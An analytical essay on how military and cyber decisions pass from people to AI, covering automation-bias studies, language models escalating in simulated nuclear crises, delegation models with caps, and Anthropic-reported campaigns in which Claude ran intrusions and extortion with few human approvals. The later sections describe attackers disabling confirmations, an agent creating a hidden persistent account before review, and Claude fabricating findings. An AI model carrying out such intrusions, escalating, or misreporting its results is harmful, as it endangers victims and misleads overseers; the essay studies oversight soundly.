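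Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice rounds changed less often, and everyone changed more often when the task was harder. When the source was supposedly well tested, people followed the human analyst more than the AI, but when it was still in testing they followed the AI more.

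Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could always check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

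Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and AI lessons may explain the gap, although they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more common. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of advice was described as well tested, and whether the source was a person or an AI made little difference. Officers with this habit would keep more real authority than they would under the overload model, because they would reserve their trust for systems that had proved reliable.

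The study also reports high rates of algorithm aversion, but these probably overstate how much people distrusted the AI. It counts cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 45.1%. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, so these figures would mean that people rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The study appears to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

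Both experiments may underestimate how much influence advice has in practice, because participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An officer who sees the software's answer first may never form their own. Refusing advice can also take effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A form that requires one click to approve the software's advice but a written explanation to refuse it would therefore give the software more real authority without changing anyone's formal rights.

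### Language models as staff planners

A plan is harder to check than the shape of a wing. On 18 July 2025, a team on a US Army War College course played a war game about the Pacific with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of problems in earlier trials. As soon as the players were allowed to use it, they asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

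In another exercise that month, trainee Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply accept it. But neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered a serious gap. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to language models being unable to reason about unprecedented situations. That explanation seems too strong, since the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the students overlooked it too. The exercise does show why omissions are hard to catch in review, since the reader has nothing to disagree with when an option is missing.

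Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, is now an old model. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, criticised Donovan for poor calculation and geographical reasoning, but those faults are weak evidence of what newer models can do. The players' deference may outlast them, since people have more reason to defer to a better model.

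Staffs can also build in a human check. In a November 2025 exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, an AI system predicted how the enemy would react, and groups of officers then met to discuss and validate its output (Hauck, 2026, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*).

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders consult language models in a crisis, it matters whether those models lean towards escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

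In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, a category that includes alerts and posturing as well as threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents made its already severe choices worse. No model made a concession, even when losing. The most conciliatory move any model chose was a return to the starting position.

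Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game, whereas with a deadline it reached tactical nuclear use in every game and won 75% of them. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from other differences between the scenarios, but the result suggests that time pressure could affect an AI adviser as well as the leader it advises. The leader would then get more extreme recommendations when there was least time to check them.

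Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models show how the models behave, not how people would. They think the models escalate partly because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Their objection is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as forecasts of a war between human leaders. The objection is weaker here, because anyone who gets advice from a model needs to know how the model behaves.

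A bigger problem is that Payne's models were playing to win rather than advising anyone. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

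GPT-5.2 seemed much more restrained in the second study than in the first, so a model's advice evidently depends on the role and the choices it is given. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. Wording had a smaller effect. Adding that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for one model, DeepSeek, by about eight percentage points. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

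The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. A leader who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different. But the test did not compare the models with human experts, and the models had to choose from a fixed list that did not include asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues also warn that their findings apply only to the versions they tested, which companies have since replaced.

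### The reply that advice is not delegation

A commander who takes advice can still refuse it, ask for more options or change the question, while one who has given the decision away must first take it back. The trainee strategists used their freedom to change the advice when they softened Donovan's proposal. Human staffs have also always chosen which options their leaders see, and few people would say that a president who picks from a staff's list has delegated the decision to the staff.

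Aghion and Tirole's model supports part of this reply. Superiors who let minor matters pass and step in on important ones still have real authority, because they choose where to use it. Even an uninformed superior can sometimes withhold approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful options. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence.

Asking again also takes much less effort with software than with a human staff. An officer could put the same question to a model five times and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be a less reliable sign that the advice is sound, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often. A human staff protects against bad advice in a different way, because its members know different things and some may object. If Maven lets 20 people do targeting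 work that once took more than 2,000, as Kahn and colleagues report, far fewer people are there to object.

The strength of the reply depends on how many decisions there are and how much the person already knows. It is strong for decisions about an operation's purpose and limits, because leaders make few of them, often have weeks to think, and have their own opinions and advisers. It is weak when one officer must approve a list of 300 targets by evening. This counts against the claim that advice takes over high-level decisions early, because overload mostly affects lower-level decisions. At the top, software would have to gain influence in subtler ways, by leaving options out or by supplying the assessments that leaders rely on.

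Organisations can also weaken the right of staff to refuse an algorithm's advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who follows such a procedure is carrying out senior officers' decision that the software's answer should normally stand, rather than showing automation bias. The senior officers have then in effect delegated the decision to the software, even though it formally only gives advice.

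### Telling a real review from a formality

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting refusals to test whether a review is more than a formality, but they warn that subordinates may not make proposals they expect to be refused. Software that has learned what a commander approves would similarly leave out proposals the commander would probably refuse. A commander who approves everything might therefore have complete control, because the software offers only what the commander wants, or almost none, because the commander accepts whatever it offers.

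Planted errors would give better evidence than refusal rates of whether reviewers are really checking recommendations. Suppose an organisation mixes 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong into a batch of 1,000, and removes them before anyone can act on them. Two reviewers each refuse 40 recommendations. One catches 38 of the planted errors, while the other catches two, which is the number expected from refusing at random.

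This method does not work for decisions as rare as going to war. Researchers could instead give several experienced staffs the same simulated crisis but different lists of options from an AI system. If the staffs' final decisions mostly follow the lists, the system has a good deal of real authority. Other staffs could write down their own options before seeing the AI's, which would show how much starting from the AI's list narrows people's thinking.

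In a real operation, investigators have to rely on records. They can compare the time a reviewer spent on each decision with the time a proper check takes, and see whether the reviewer spent longer when more was at stake. They can also find out whether the reviewer had any source besides the software. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had little time and no other source, so its approval was close to a formality. Requests for other options and changes to the plan after a review are good signs. Outsiders rarely see records this detailed, and accounts conflict over how long Israeli officers spent on each name from the Lavender system.

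### The order this view predicts

Advice gains real authority first where software has far more information than the person who signs, and where that person has many decisions to make. That gives roughly this order:

| Order | Decision | How software gains real authority over it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target choice | It produces more candidates than people can check |
| 2 | Assessment | People see its summary instead of the raw reports and images |
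| 3 | Plan | It writes and ranks options faster than a staff can compare them |
| 4 | Commitment | A person approves the attack, but relies on its target, plan and estimate of the risks |
| 5 | Execution | People who act by hand keep control until they give up the controls, apart from cues such as when to release a bomb |
| 6 | Ending | Leaders judge whether to stop partly from its assessments |
| 7 | Limits | It estimates the harm or risk that leaders are deciding whether to accept |
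| 8 | Purpose | It affects which threats and opportunities leaders notice |

Execution comes first in the other three orders but fifth in this one. A pilot may fly every mission by hand while software chooses the targets and a commander barely looks at them. An observer who checked only who was flying would conclude that people were still in charge.

Formal authority would follow later, in much the same order. After a staff has approved nearly every recommendation for a year, removing the approval step looks like a way to save time. Some approval steps may stay permanently because a law requires them or because someone has to answer for the result. US policy, for example, requires positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it does not cover how the president's options were drawn up.

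## Where the four predictions disagree, and how to test them

Under all four predictions, people still decide an operation's purpose after handing every other decision to AI agents. The predictions disagree mainly about targets, commitment and execution, because they differ on which drawbacks matter most when people delegate. A simple model from economics can be used to compare those drawbacks.

### A rule for when to delegate

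In 1977 the economist Bengt Holmström described a principal who has the right to decide and an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. As Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias*, the principal can use the agent's knowledge only by giving the agent some freedom, which the agent can use to move the decision toward what it wants. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that handing over the decision was better for the principal than only asking the agent for information, unless the conflict of interest was large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

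For AI agents, a simplified version of the rule is to delegate when

b² + A < P + D

- b is the agent's bias, meaning how far its choices lie, on average, from what the principal would want with the same information. Training may have given the agent slightly wrong goals, or its instructions may have left something out.
- A is the agent's error, the average squared size of its random mistakes.
- P is the principal's error, measured in the same way, when a person decides alone.
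- D is the cost of delay, or what the principal loses while a person makes up their mind.

Squaring makes a miss of 20 four times as bad as a miss of 10. The agent misses by b plus a random amount that averages zero, so its average squared miss is b² + A.

The classic models assume that the agent knows exactly which action is right and that waiting does no harm, so A and D are simplifying additions. The assumption that a lost minute and a wrong target can be measured in the same unit is another. The rule also leaves out people's preference for keeping control. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) suggests that modellers could include this preference by requiring the machine to outperform the person by some factor before the person adopts it.

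The rule applies to one decision at a time. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a principal needs an agent whose values match their own almost perfectly to delegate every possible decision to it. A commander needs a much looser match to let an agent steer a drone.

### What a cap adds

Suppose a commander has 200 drones and must decide how many to send against a scattered formation. As far as the commander knows, the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best guess is 50, with an average squared error of about 833. An agent that watches the area knows the right number but always prefers to send ten more. Its squared error is 10², or 100, so the commander should let it decide.

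The commander can do a little better by forbidding the agent to send more than 90. Holmström proved that, with losses and uncertainty of this kind, the best rule lets the agent choose freely within a range. Ball and Gao's condition sets the top of that range at the number the commander would pick knowing only that the agent wanted at least that many.

| Extra drones the agent prefers | Loss if the commander decides | Loss if the agent decides freely | Best cap | Loss under the cap |
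|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 833 | 100 | 90 | 87 |
| 30 | 833 | 900 | 70 | 540 |
| 50 | 833 | 2,500 | 50 | 833 |

The middle row matters most for AI. An agent that wants 30 extra drones does worse than the commander's blind guess without a cap but much better than the guess with one, so people can use agents they do not fully trust. In the last row the agent always sends 50, which is what the commander would have done without it. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) likewise finds no value in delegating a single decision once the bias reaches half the range.

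Rules of engagement are this kind of cap. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US military law handbook, describes them partly as a limit that keeps American forces from triggering unwanted escalation. Some weapons and tactics require permission from the president, the defense secretary or a senior theatre commander. Commanders can generally use the rest without asking, unless someone adds a restriction. A textbook chapter also called *Rules of Engagement* notes that such rules never specify how soldiers should carry out a mission.

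Trading limits, such as brokers' preset caps on credit and capital, serve the same purpose with numbers. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lets firms raise a limit temporarily under its *Market Access Rule* guidance, but someone has to approve the increase and the limit should then return to its old value.

A principal can set either kind of cap in advance, without knowing the right action in each case. The cap removes the choices where the agent's bias would do most harm and lets the agent use what it knows to choose among the rest. Unlike trading limits, rules of engagement leave unit commanders the right and duty to defend their units, whatever restrictions apply to the mission, so the cap loosens where delay could be fatal.

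A short list of permitted choices can work better than a cap. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a continuous range of permitted choices is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which a continuous range is not best. In drone terms, suppose the commander always wants either 40 or 90 drones, and the agent always wants ten more. If the commander permits only those two numbers, the agent picks the nearer one, which is the number the commander wants. Any cap high enough to allow 90 lets the agent send 50 when the commander wants 40. An approved list of targets or attack plans is more like this short list than a cap.

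An opponent who learns the cap can also exploit it, for instance by sending one more boat than the defender's agent may engage. Jia finds that a principal who knows only the average situation, and fears the worst possible pattern of situations, should draw the cap at random and then tell the agent the result. In war, an opponent may deliberately try to create that worst case, which is a mathematical device in Jia's model.

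Commanders also don't know an agent's bias as exactly as the drone example assumes. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that if the principal dislikes large losses strongly enough, the same simple cap is best for every agent, whatever its bias. That is convenient for an armed force that buys agents from several suppliers.

Separate caps may also miss the combined effect of several actions. FINRA criticises firms that rely on many stand-alone controls without considering the total. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* gives a theoretical reason for a joint limit, which can leave an agent some useful freedom even when separate caps would leave none.

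### Three cases with invented numbers

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Each column has its own unit, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| | Fire at a supersonic missile | Choose the next machine inside a network | Choose war aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's bias, b² | 1 | 8 | 50 |
| Agent's error, A | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| **Loss if the agent decides freely** | **5** | **12** | **70** |
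| Loss if the agent decides under a cap | 5 | 5 | No usable cap |
| Person's error, P | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Cost of delay, D | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| **Loss if a person decides** | **63** | **7** | **30** |

The ship's crew judges missiles better than the agent does, but this one may hit the ship before they finish judging it. The decision therefore goes to the agent because of the cost of delay, as the view based on deadlines predicts. If an aircraft overhead gave the crew two more minutes, D might fall to 1. Their total would then be 4, below the agent's 5, and they should keep the decision.

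Delay does little harm to the network intruder. An unrestricted agent might stray into another organisation's computers or damage something its operator wanted to leave alone, so its bias is large and a person should choose. The operator could instead confine it to one organisation, forbid it to change anything and limit the number of steps. These limits cut the agent's loss from 12 to 5, less than the operator's 7. The operator also sees enough results to check whether the agent's error is 4. A measurable error and a cap on losses are central to the trading view.

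Bias is the largest term in the choice of war aims. A junior officer is told the purpose of the mission by superiors, but nobody can give a head of government a complete statement of what the country values, so an agent would have to guess it. Even a perfectly informed agent, with A at zero, would lose 50, compared with the leader's 30. Command doctrine emphasizes bias at the top of the hierarchy and P at the bottom, where headquarters knows less about the road ahead than the squad on it.

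The advice view measures who decides in a different way, so it does not appear in the inequality. Suppose people keep all three decisions and software only recommends. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the software has real authority when it can find the answer and the person cannot. If the crew can find the answer 10% of the time and the software can 90% of the time, the software has real authority in 81% of cases. For an operator at 50% and software at 80%, the figure is 40%. For a leader at 80% and software at 50%, it is 10%.

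The leader's figure assumes that the leader has other sources of information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's argument to AI systems that select options and frame the trade-offs between them. *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, uses its title to describe states' reliance on private systems to produce and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions that commanders still make. If all the leader's briefings came from the same software, and the leader could judge independently only 20% of the time, the software's real authority over war aims would rise from 10% to 40%.

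### The predictions side by side

In this table, 1 marks the decision that passes to AI first and 8 the one that passes last. The first three columns show the order in which formal authority passes, and the fourth shows the order for real authority.

| Decision | Command doctrine | Deadlines | Measurement and caps | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Limits | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
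| Target choice | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plan | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Commitment | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Assessment | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ending | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A campaign in which people set the purpose and an agent carried out the steps fits the first three columns equally well, so it doesn't help to choose among them. The eight decisions form 28 pairs, and command doctrine and the trading view order only two of them differently: plan versus target choice, and limits versus ending. Command doctrine and deadlines order five pairs differently, and four of those pair assessment or planning with target choice or commitment.

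The order in which decisions are handed over will therefore rarely be enough to distinguish command doctrine from the trading view. Comparing the same decision across operations is a better test. The trading view predicts that agents will choose whom to answer on social media long before they choose which building to bomb, while command doctrine could allow a subordinate to make either choice.

### Level or deadline

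The most useful test cases are grave decisions with short deadlines and minor decisions with long ones. If governments let agents commit to dangerous attacks when they have only seconds to act, but keep people choosing routine steps in slow operations, deadlines matter more than the level of the decision. The opposite pattern would suggest that level matters more. So would evidence that a force bought earlier warning or hardened its communications to keep a grave decision with people.

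Spies with a working connection and months to spare are a good test of whether time pressure drives delegation. If they still hand routine steps to an agent, time pressure cannot be the main reason, although they may simply want to run more operations with the same staff. An investigator would have to check whether the queue of work was harming their operations, since a long queue raises D even when no single step is urgent. Without evidence of such harm, the case counts against deadlines as the explanation.

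### Whether a brief approval is a human decision

States do not agree on what human control requires. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO asks for appropriate levels of judgment and care. Neither phrase sets a minimum review time.

A better test is whether reviewers change what happens. If they catch bad proposals, including planted ones, their approval is a human decision even if it takes ten seconds, since they may have studied the target the day before. If the same attacks would have gone ahead without the reviewers, the software made the decision and the advice view gains support. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for finding out how many agents one expert can reliably oversee, so there is no accepted ratio to use instead.

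Removing an approval step does not prove that the step had no effect on decisions. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An organisation might therefore drop a veto that did affect decisions because keeping it left the organisation worse off.

### Who pays for mistakes

The rule so far assumes that whoever delegates suffers the full cost of mistakes. Let w be the share they actually bear, while the cost of delay falls on them in full. They then delegate when

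w(b² + A − P) < D

In the network example without a cap, b² + A − P is 12 − 5, or 7, and D is 2. An operator who bears the whole loss keeps the decision, but one who bears a fifth of it counts only 1.4, which is less than D, and hands the decision over. If the trading view is right, criminals should drop approvals before intelligence services do, even with the same model and a similar task. If both drop them at the same point, the loss from mistakes matters less than the trading view implies.

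Criminals may also delegate because they lack skills, which makes P large. Comparing experienced criminals with novices would help test this. If experienced criminals drop approvals too, the likelier reason is that criminals have little to lose, but if only novices do, the likelier reason is lack of skill. States also vary, since a service that does not mind being caught has less to lose than one that needs to stay hidden for years.

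### Whether failures bring decisions back

In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) repeat an older description of delegated rights as "loaned, not owned", since a superior can always overrule a subordinate. Taking a decision back still causes some loss, however. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who lets a subordinate start work without approval and can stop it later, but only at a loss. That superior steps in only when continuing would cause a greater loss than stopping, so the superior will not take a decision back over many small failures, even if people regret having delegated it.

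People may also become worse at a decision after handing it over. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a human worker and an AI. Suppose the AI identifies the employer's preferred option 80% of the time, and the worker values that option half as much as their own favourite. In a simple version of the model, the worker tries hard enough to find the answer 60% of the time when they have the final say, but only 20% when the AI has it. An employer may even prefer a less reliable AI to keep the worker alert. In the delegation rule, P rises after delegation, which makes a reversal less attractive.

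What people do after a failure can help separate the views:

| Response to a failure | View it favours |
|---|---|
| People restore approvals, then relax them as the agent's record improves | Command doctrine, where trust grows with experience |
| People take back only the decisions they have time to make | Deadlines |
| Agents keep the decision under tighter numerical limits | Measurement and caps |
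| People add a signature but no time or information for a real check | Advice |

If nothing changes after a damaging failure, the reason may be that the people in charge were not the ones harmed. Any change also has to be caused by the failure, since a new government may restore approval requirements for political reasons, as American presidents have done with air strikes.

### How to score a campaign

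Each of the eight decisions in a campaign gets one of four scores.

| Score | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Person | Someone chose, or changed or seriously checked what software proposed |
| Approval only | Software proposed, someone agreed, and nothing indicates a real check |
| Software | Software chose within set limits, and nobody approved the particular case |
| Unknown | No source describes who chose |

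If a source doesn't mention a decision, the score is "unknown", not "person". When people and software share a decision, each part needs its own score. For example, if an operator names a company and an agent picks the machines inside it, the choice of company scores "person" and the choice of machines scores "software". A decision made by a fixed routine such as Phalanx also scores "software", with a note that the routine is not an agent.

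A prediction fails on a pair of decisions when software holds the one predicted to pass later while a person still holds the one predicted to pass earlier. For example, if software chooses the targets but people carry out every attack by hand, the case counts against the first three views and supports the advice view. A decision marked "approval only" counts as held by a person for formal authority and by software for real authority. Reporting both counts avoids deciding the result in advance by taking a side in the argument about brief approvals.

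Most campaigns show only whether a person or software made each decision at one moment, not when the decision was handed to software. A decision that software makes in many campaigns was presumably handed over earlier than one it makes in few. This inference is weaker if some groups start with an agent that does nearly everything, because those groups never hand over decisions one at a time.

### Who keeps the record

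AI companies can see what operators ask their own models to do, sometimes in great detail, but not the meeting where people chose the target or the work the same group did with a competitor's model. Their accounts therefore probably overstate the agent's share of the decisions. Security firms have a commercial incentive to overstate it too, because an attack that a machine ran almost alone is better advertising for the defences they sell than one in which a person did most of the thinking.

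Careless attackers are also easier to catch. Suppose 100 groups review every step and another 100 let their agents run freely, and investigators catch 5% of the careful groups and 40% of the careless ones. The public record would then contain five careful groups and 40 careless ones, so almost nine in ten known groups would be careless, although the true share is half. This could falsely support the idea that people who have little to lose delegate more, since they may also take less trouble to hide.

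Armed forces report on their own restraint, and they have legal and diplomatic reasons to say that a person approved each attack. They can also classify the records of how long the approval took. Former officers and outside critics sometimes supply the missing details, but they have their own motives.

Cyber reports therefore probably overstate how much agents decide, and military reports probably understate it. An apparent difference between an intrusion and an air campaign could be due entirely to who wrote the account, so it is safer to compare operations of the same kind. Statements are most credible when they go against the speaker's interest, as when an AI company reports that people did most of the work or an army admits that nobody checked a target.

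## Cyber campaigns in which people kept the approvals

Since mid-2025, investigators have documented several hacking campaigns in which AI agents did most of the work but people still made some of the decisions. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models the attackers used. Anthropic gives each group a label beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group".

### An extortionist who left the details to software

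Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The criminal may have attacked 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on a user's computer, for much of the work.

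The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities among targets. Anthropic says Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions" within that guidance. It worked out how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also analysed stolen financial records to set the demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

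"Strategic" may overstate the decision about how much to demand from a victim, because the criminal had already chosen to make money through extortion and the amount was part of how to carry that out. Claude also drafted "profit plans", which recommended one of several ways to make money from the same data, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data or threatening individuals. Nobody has reported how often the criminal chose a different option.

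It is unclear how closely the criminal supervised Claude. In sample session notes that Anthropic simulated for its report, the criminal has switched off confirmations, which suggests that Claude rarely needed approval to act. But Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that people in its summer cases were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". Both descriptions could be right, since a person can direct an operation and still let software decide which files to steal and how much to demand for them.

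### Spies who stepped in less often, at graver points

The operators of GTG-1002 gave fewer instructions but kept more of the serious decisions. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, and its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and got into a handful of them.

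People first built a framework, a program that divided an intrusion into tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described this as the hardest part of the system. Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target, click a button and wait for the first findings.

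| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
| Exploring | Mapped its systems and looked for weaknesses | Whether to go on to breaking in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, at least on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take in the end, and what to keep |
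| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | No approval reported |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, where "campaign" apparently means the intrusion into one target, not the whole operation.

The percentage is the company's estimate of effort, based on the pace and volume of requests, and it is a poor guide to who made the important decisions. If an agent makes 2,000 small choices and a person makes five large ones, the agent has made more than 99% of the decisions, but the person's five may matter more than all the rest.

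Anthropic gave two examples of how the time was divided:

| Step | Claude's work | Person's review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. The reviewer's share of the time is between 1 and 14% under these figures, and 4 or 5% if every figure is in the middle of its range. Anthropic's overall estimate of human effort was higher, at 10 to 20%, so people presumably also spent time on other tasks, such as setting up each intrusion.

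### Whether the reviewers really checked

The reviewers seem to have had enough time to check properly. Most of the intrusions didn't reach six decision points, but even if all 30 had, and each review had taken 20 minutes, the total would have been 60 hours. A few people could do that in a week.

The reviewers also had a strong reason to look carefully, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. According to Anthropic, the attackers had to check every result it claimed. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher, suggests that these false claims may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded (Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

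Klein told CyberScoop that after listing a target's systems, Claude did not test them until a person had reviewed the list. Anthropic's diagram of the attack shows at least four points where someone checks the output or sends Claude back to do more work. Sending work back is good evidence of a real check, so commitment in this campaign scores "person" rather than "approval only". The score would be firmer if anyone had published how often the reviewers refused. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, complained that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene.

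The approvals also seem to have missed some serious steps. In the database example, Claude set up an account for lasting access and downloaded the results before the person reviewed anything. The person then approved the final selection of data. No one is described as approving the hidden account, though a victim might well consider it more serious than the selection of data.

Anthropic's account is also ambiguous about the stolen passwords. In one place, people authorise their use to move through a network. In another, people only review the passwords and authorise access to particularly sensitive systems. If people had only this narrower role, Claude made most of the commitments inside the network, and people made the ones before and after that stage.

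### How far to trust the account

Outside researchers were unhappy with how little they could verify. Murray and the British researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its post's claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, identifies the group more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus" actor.

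Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, found the headline figure of 90% hard to believe and thought the attack was a hybrid in which humans directed the AI. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but probably overstated.

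These criticisms are mostly about how much Claude did, not about who approved it. Mitrokotsa describes people supervising the critical decisions, and IAPS's policy memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes people who had moved from operating to supervising. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that people did the hardest part, so that admission is more believable than the 90% figure. If Claude's true share was nearer 50%, people carried out much more of the execution themselves, but execution would still be the decision they had handed over most fully.

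The campaign may also be unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese spies who wanted secrecy would probably have built something in-house, and wondered whether this group meant to be seen. If it did, it might have delegated more to AI than it would in an operation it wanted to hide.

### One operator and nine Mexican agencies

Investigators had better records of a breach that began three months later. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Researchers recovered the logs from servers that the attacker had used, so the evidence does not depend on an AI company's view of its own customers. The Israeli startup Gambit Security, which investigated the case, counted 195 million taxpayer records among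 the stolen material. Mexican authorities denied the breach, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) classifies it as a real incident based on the investigation.

The logs contain 1,088 instructions from the operator and 5,317 commands that AI executed over 34 sessions, or about five commands per instruction and 32 instructions per session. The operator gave an average of roughly 120 instructions per agency, compared with GTG-1002's four to six decision points per target.

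The two counts measure different things, since an instruction can be a goal, a question, a correction or a complaint, while Anthropic counted only critical decisions. GTG-1002's operators had also put much of their guidance into the framework beforehand, so they did not need to type it. Still, the comparison suggests that the criminal behind the Mexican breach kept directing the agent rather than leaving it to work alone.

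How often the operator made decisions is clearer than what those decisions were. Claude handled the intrusion itself, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed data from the servers, and the operator used that analysis to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Curtis Simpson of Gambit said the operator learned from the AI's reports which internal targets to attack next (Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*). A person still assigned each new task, but one AI model had often worked out what another should do next, which is close to real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

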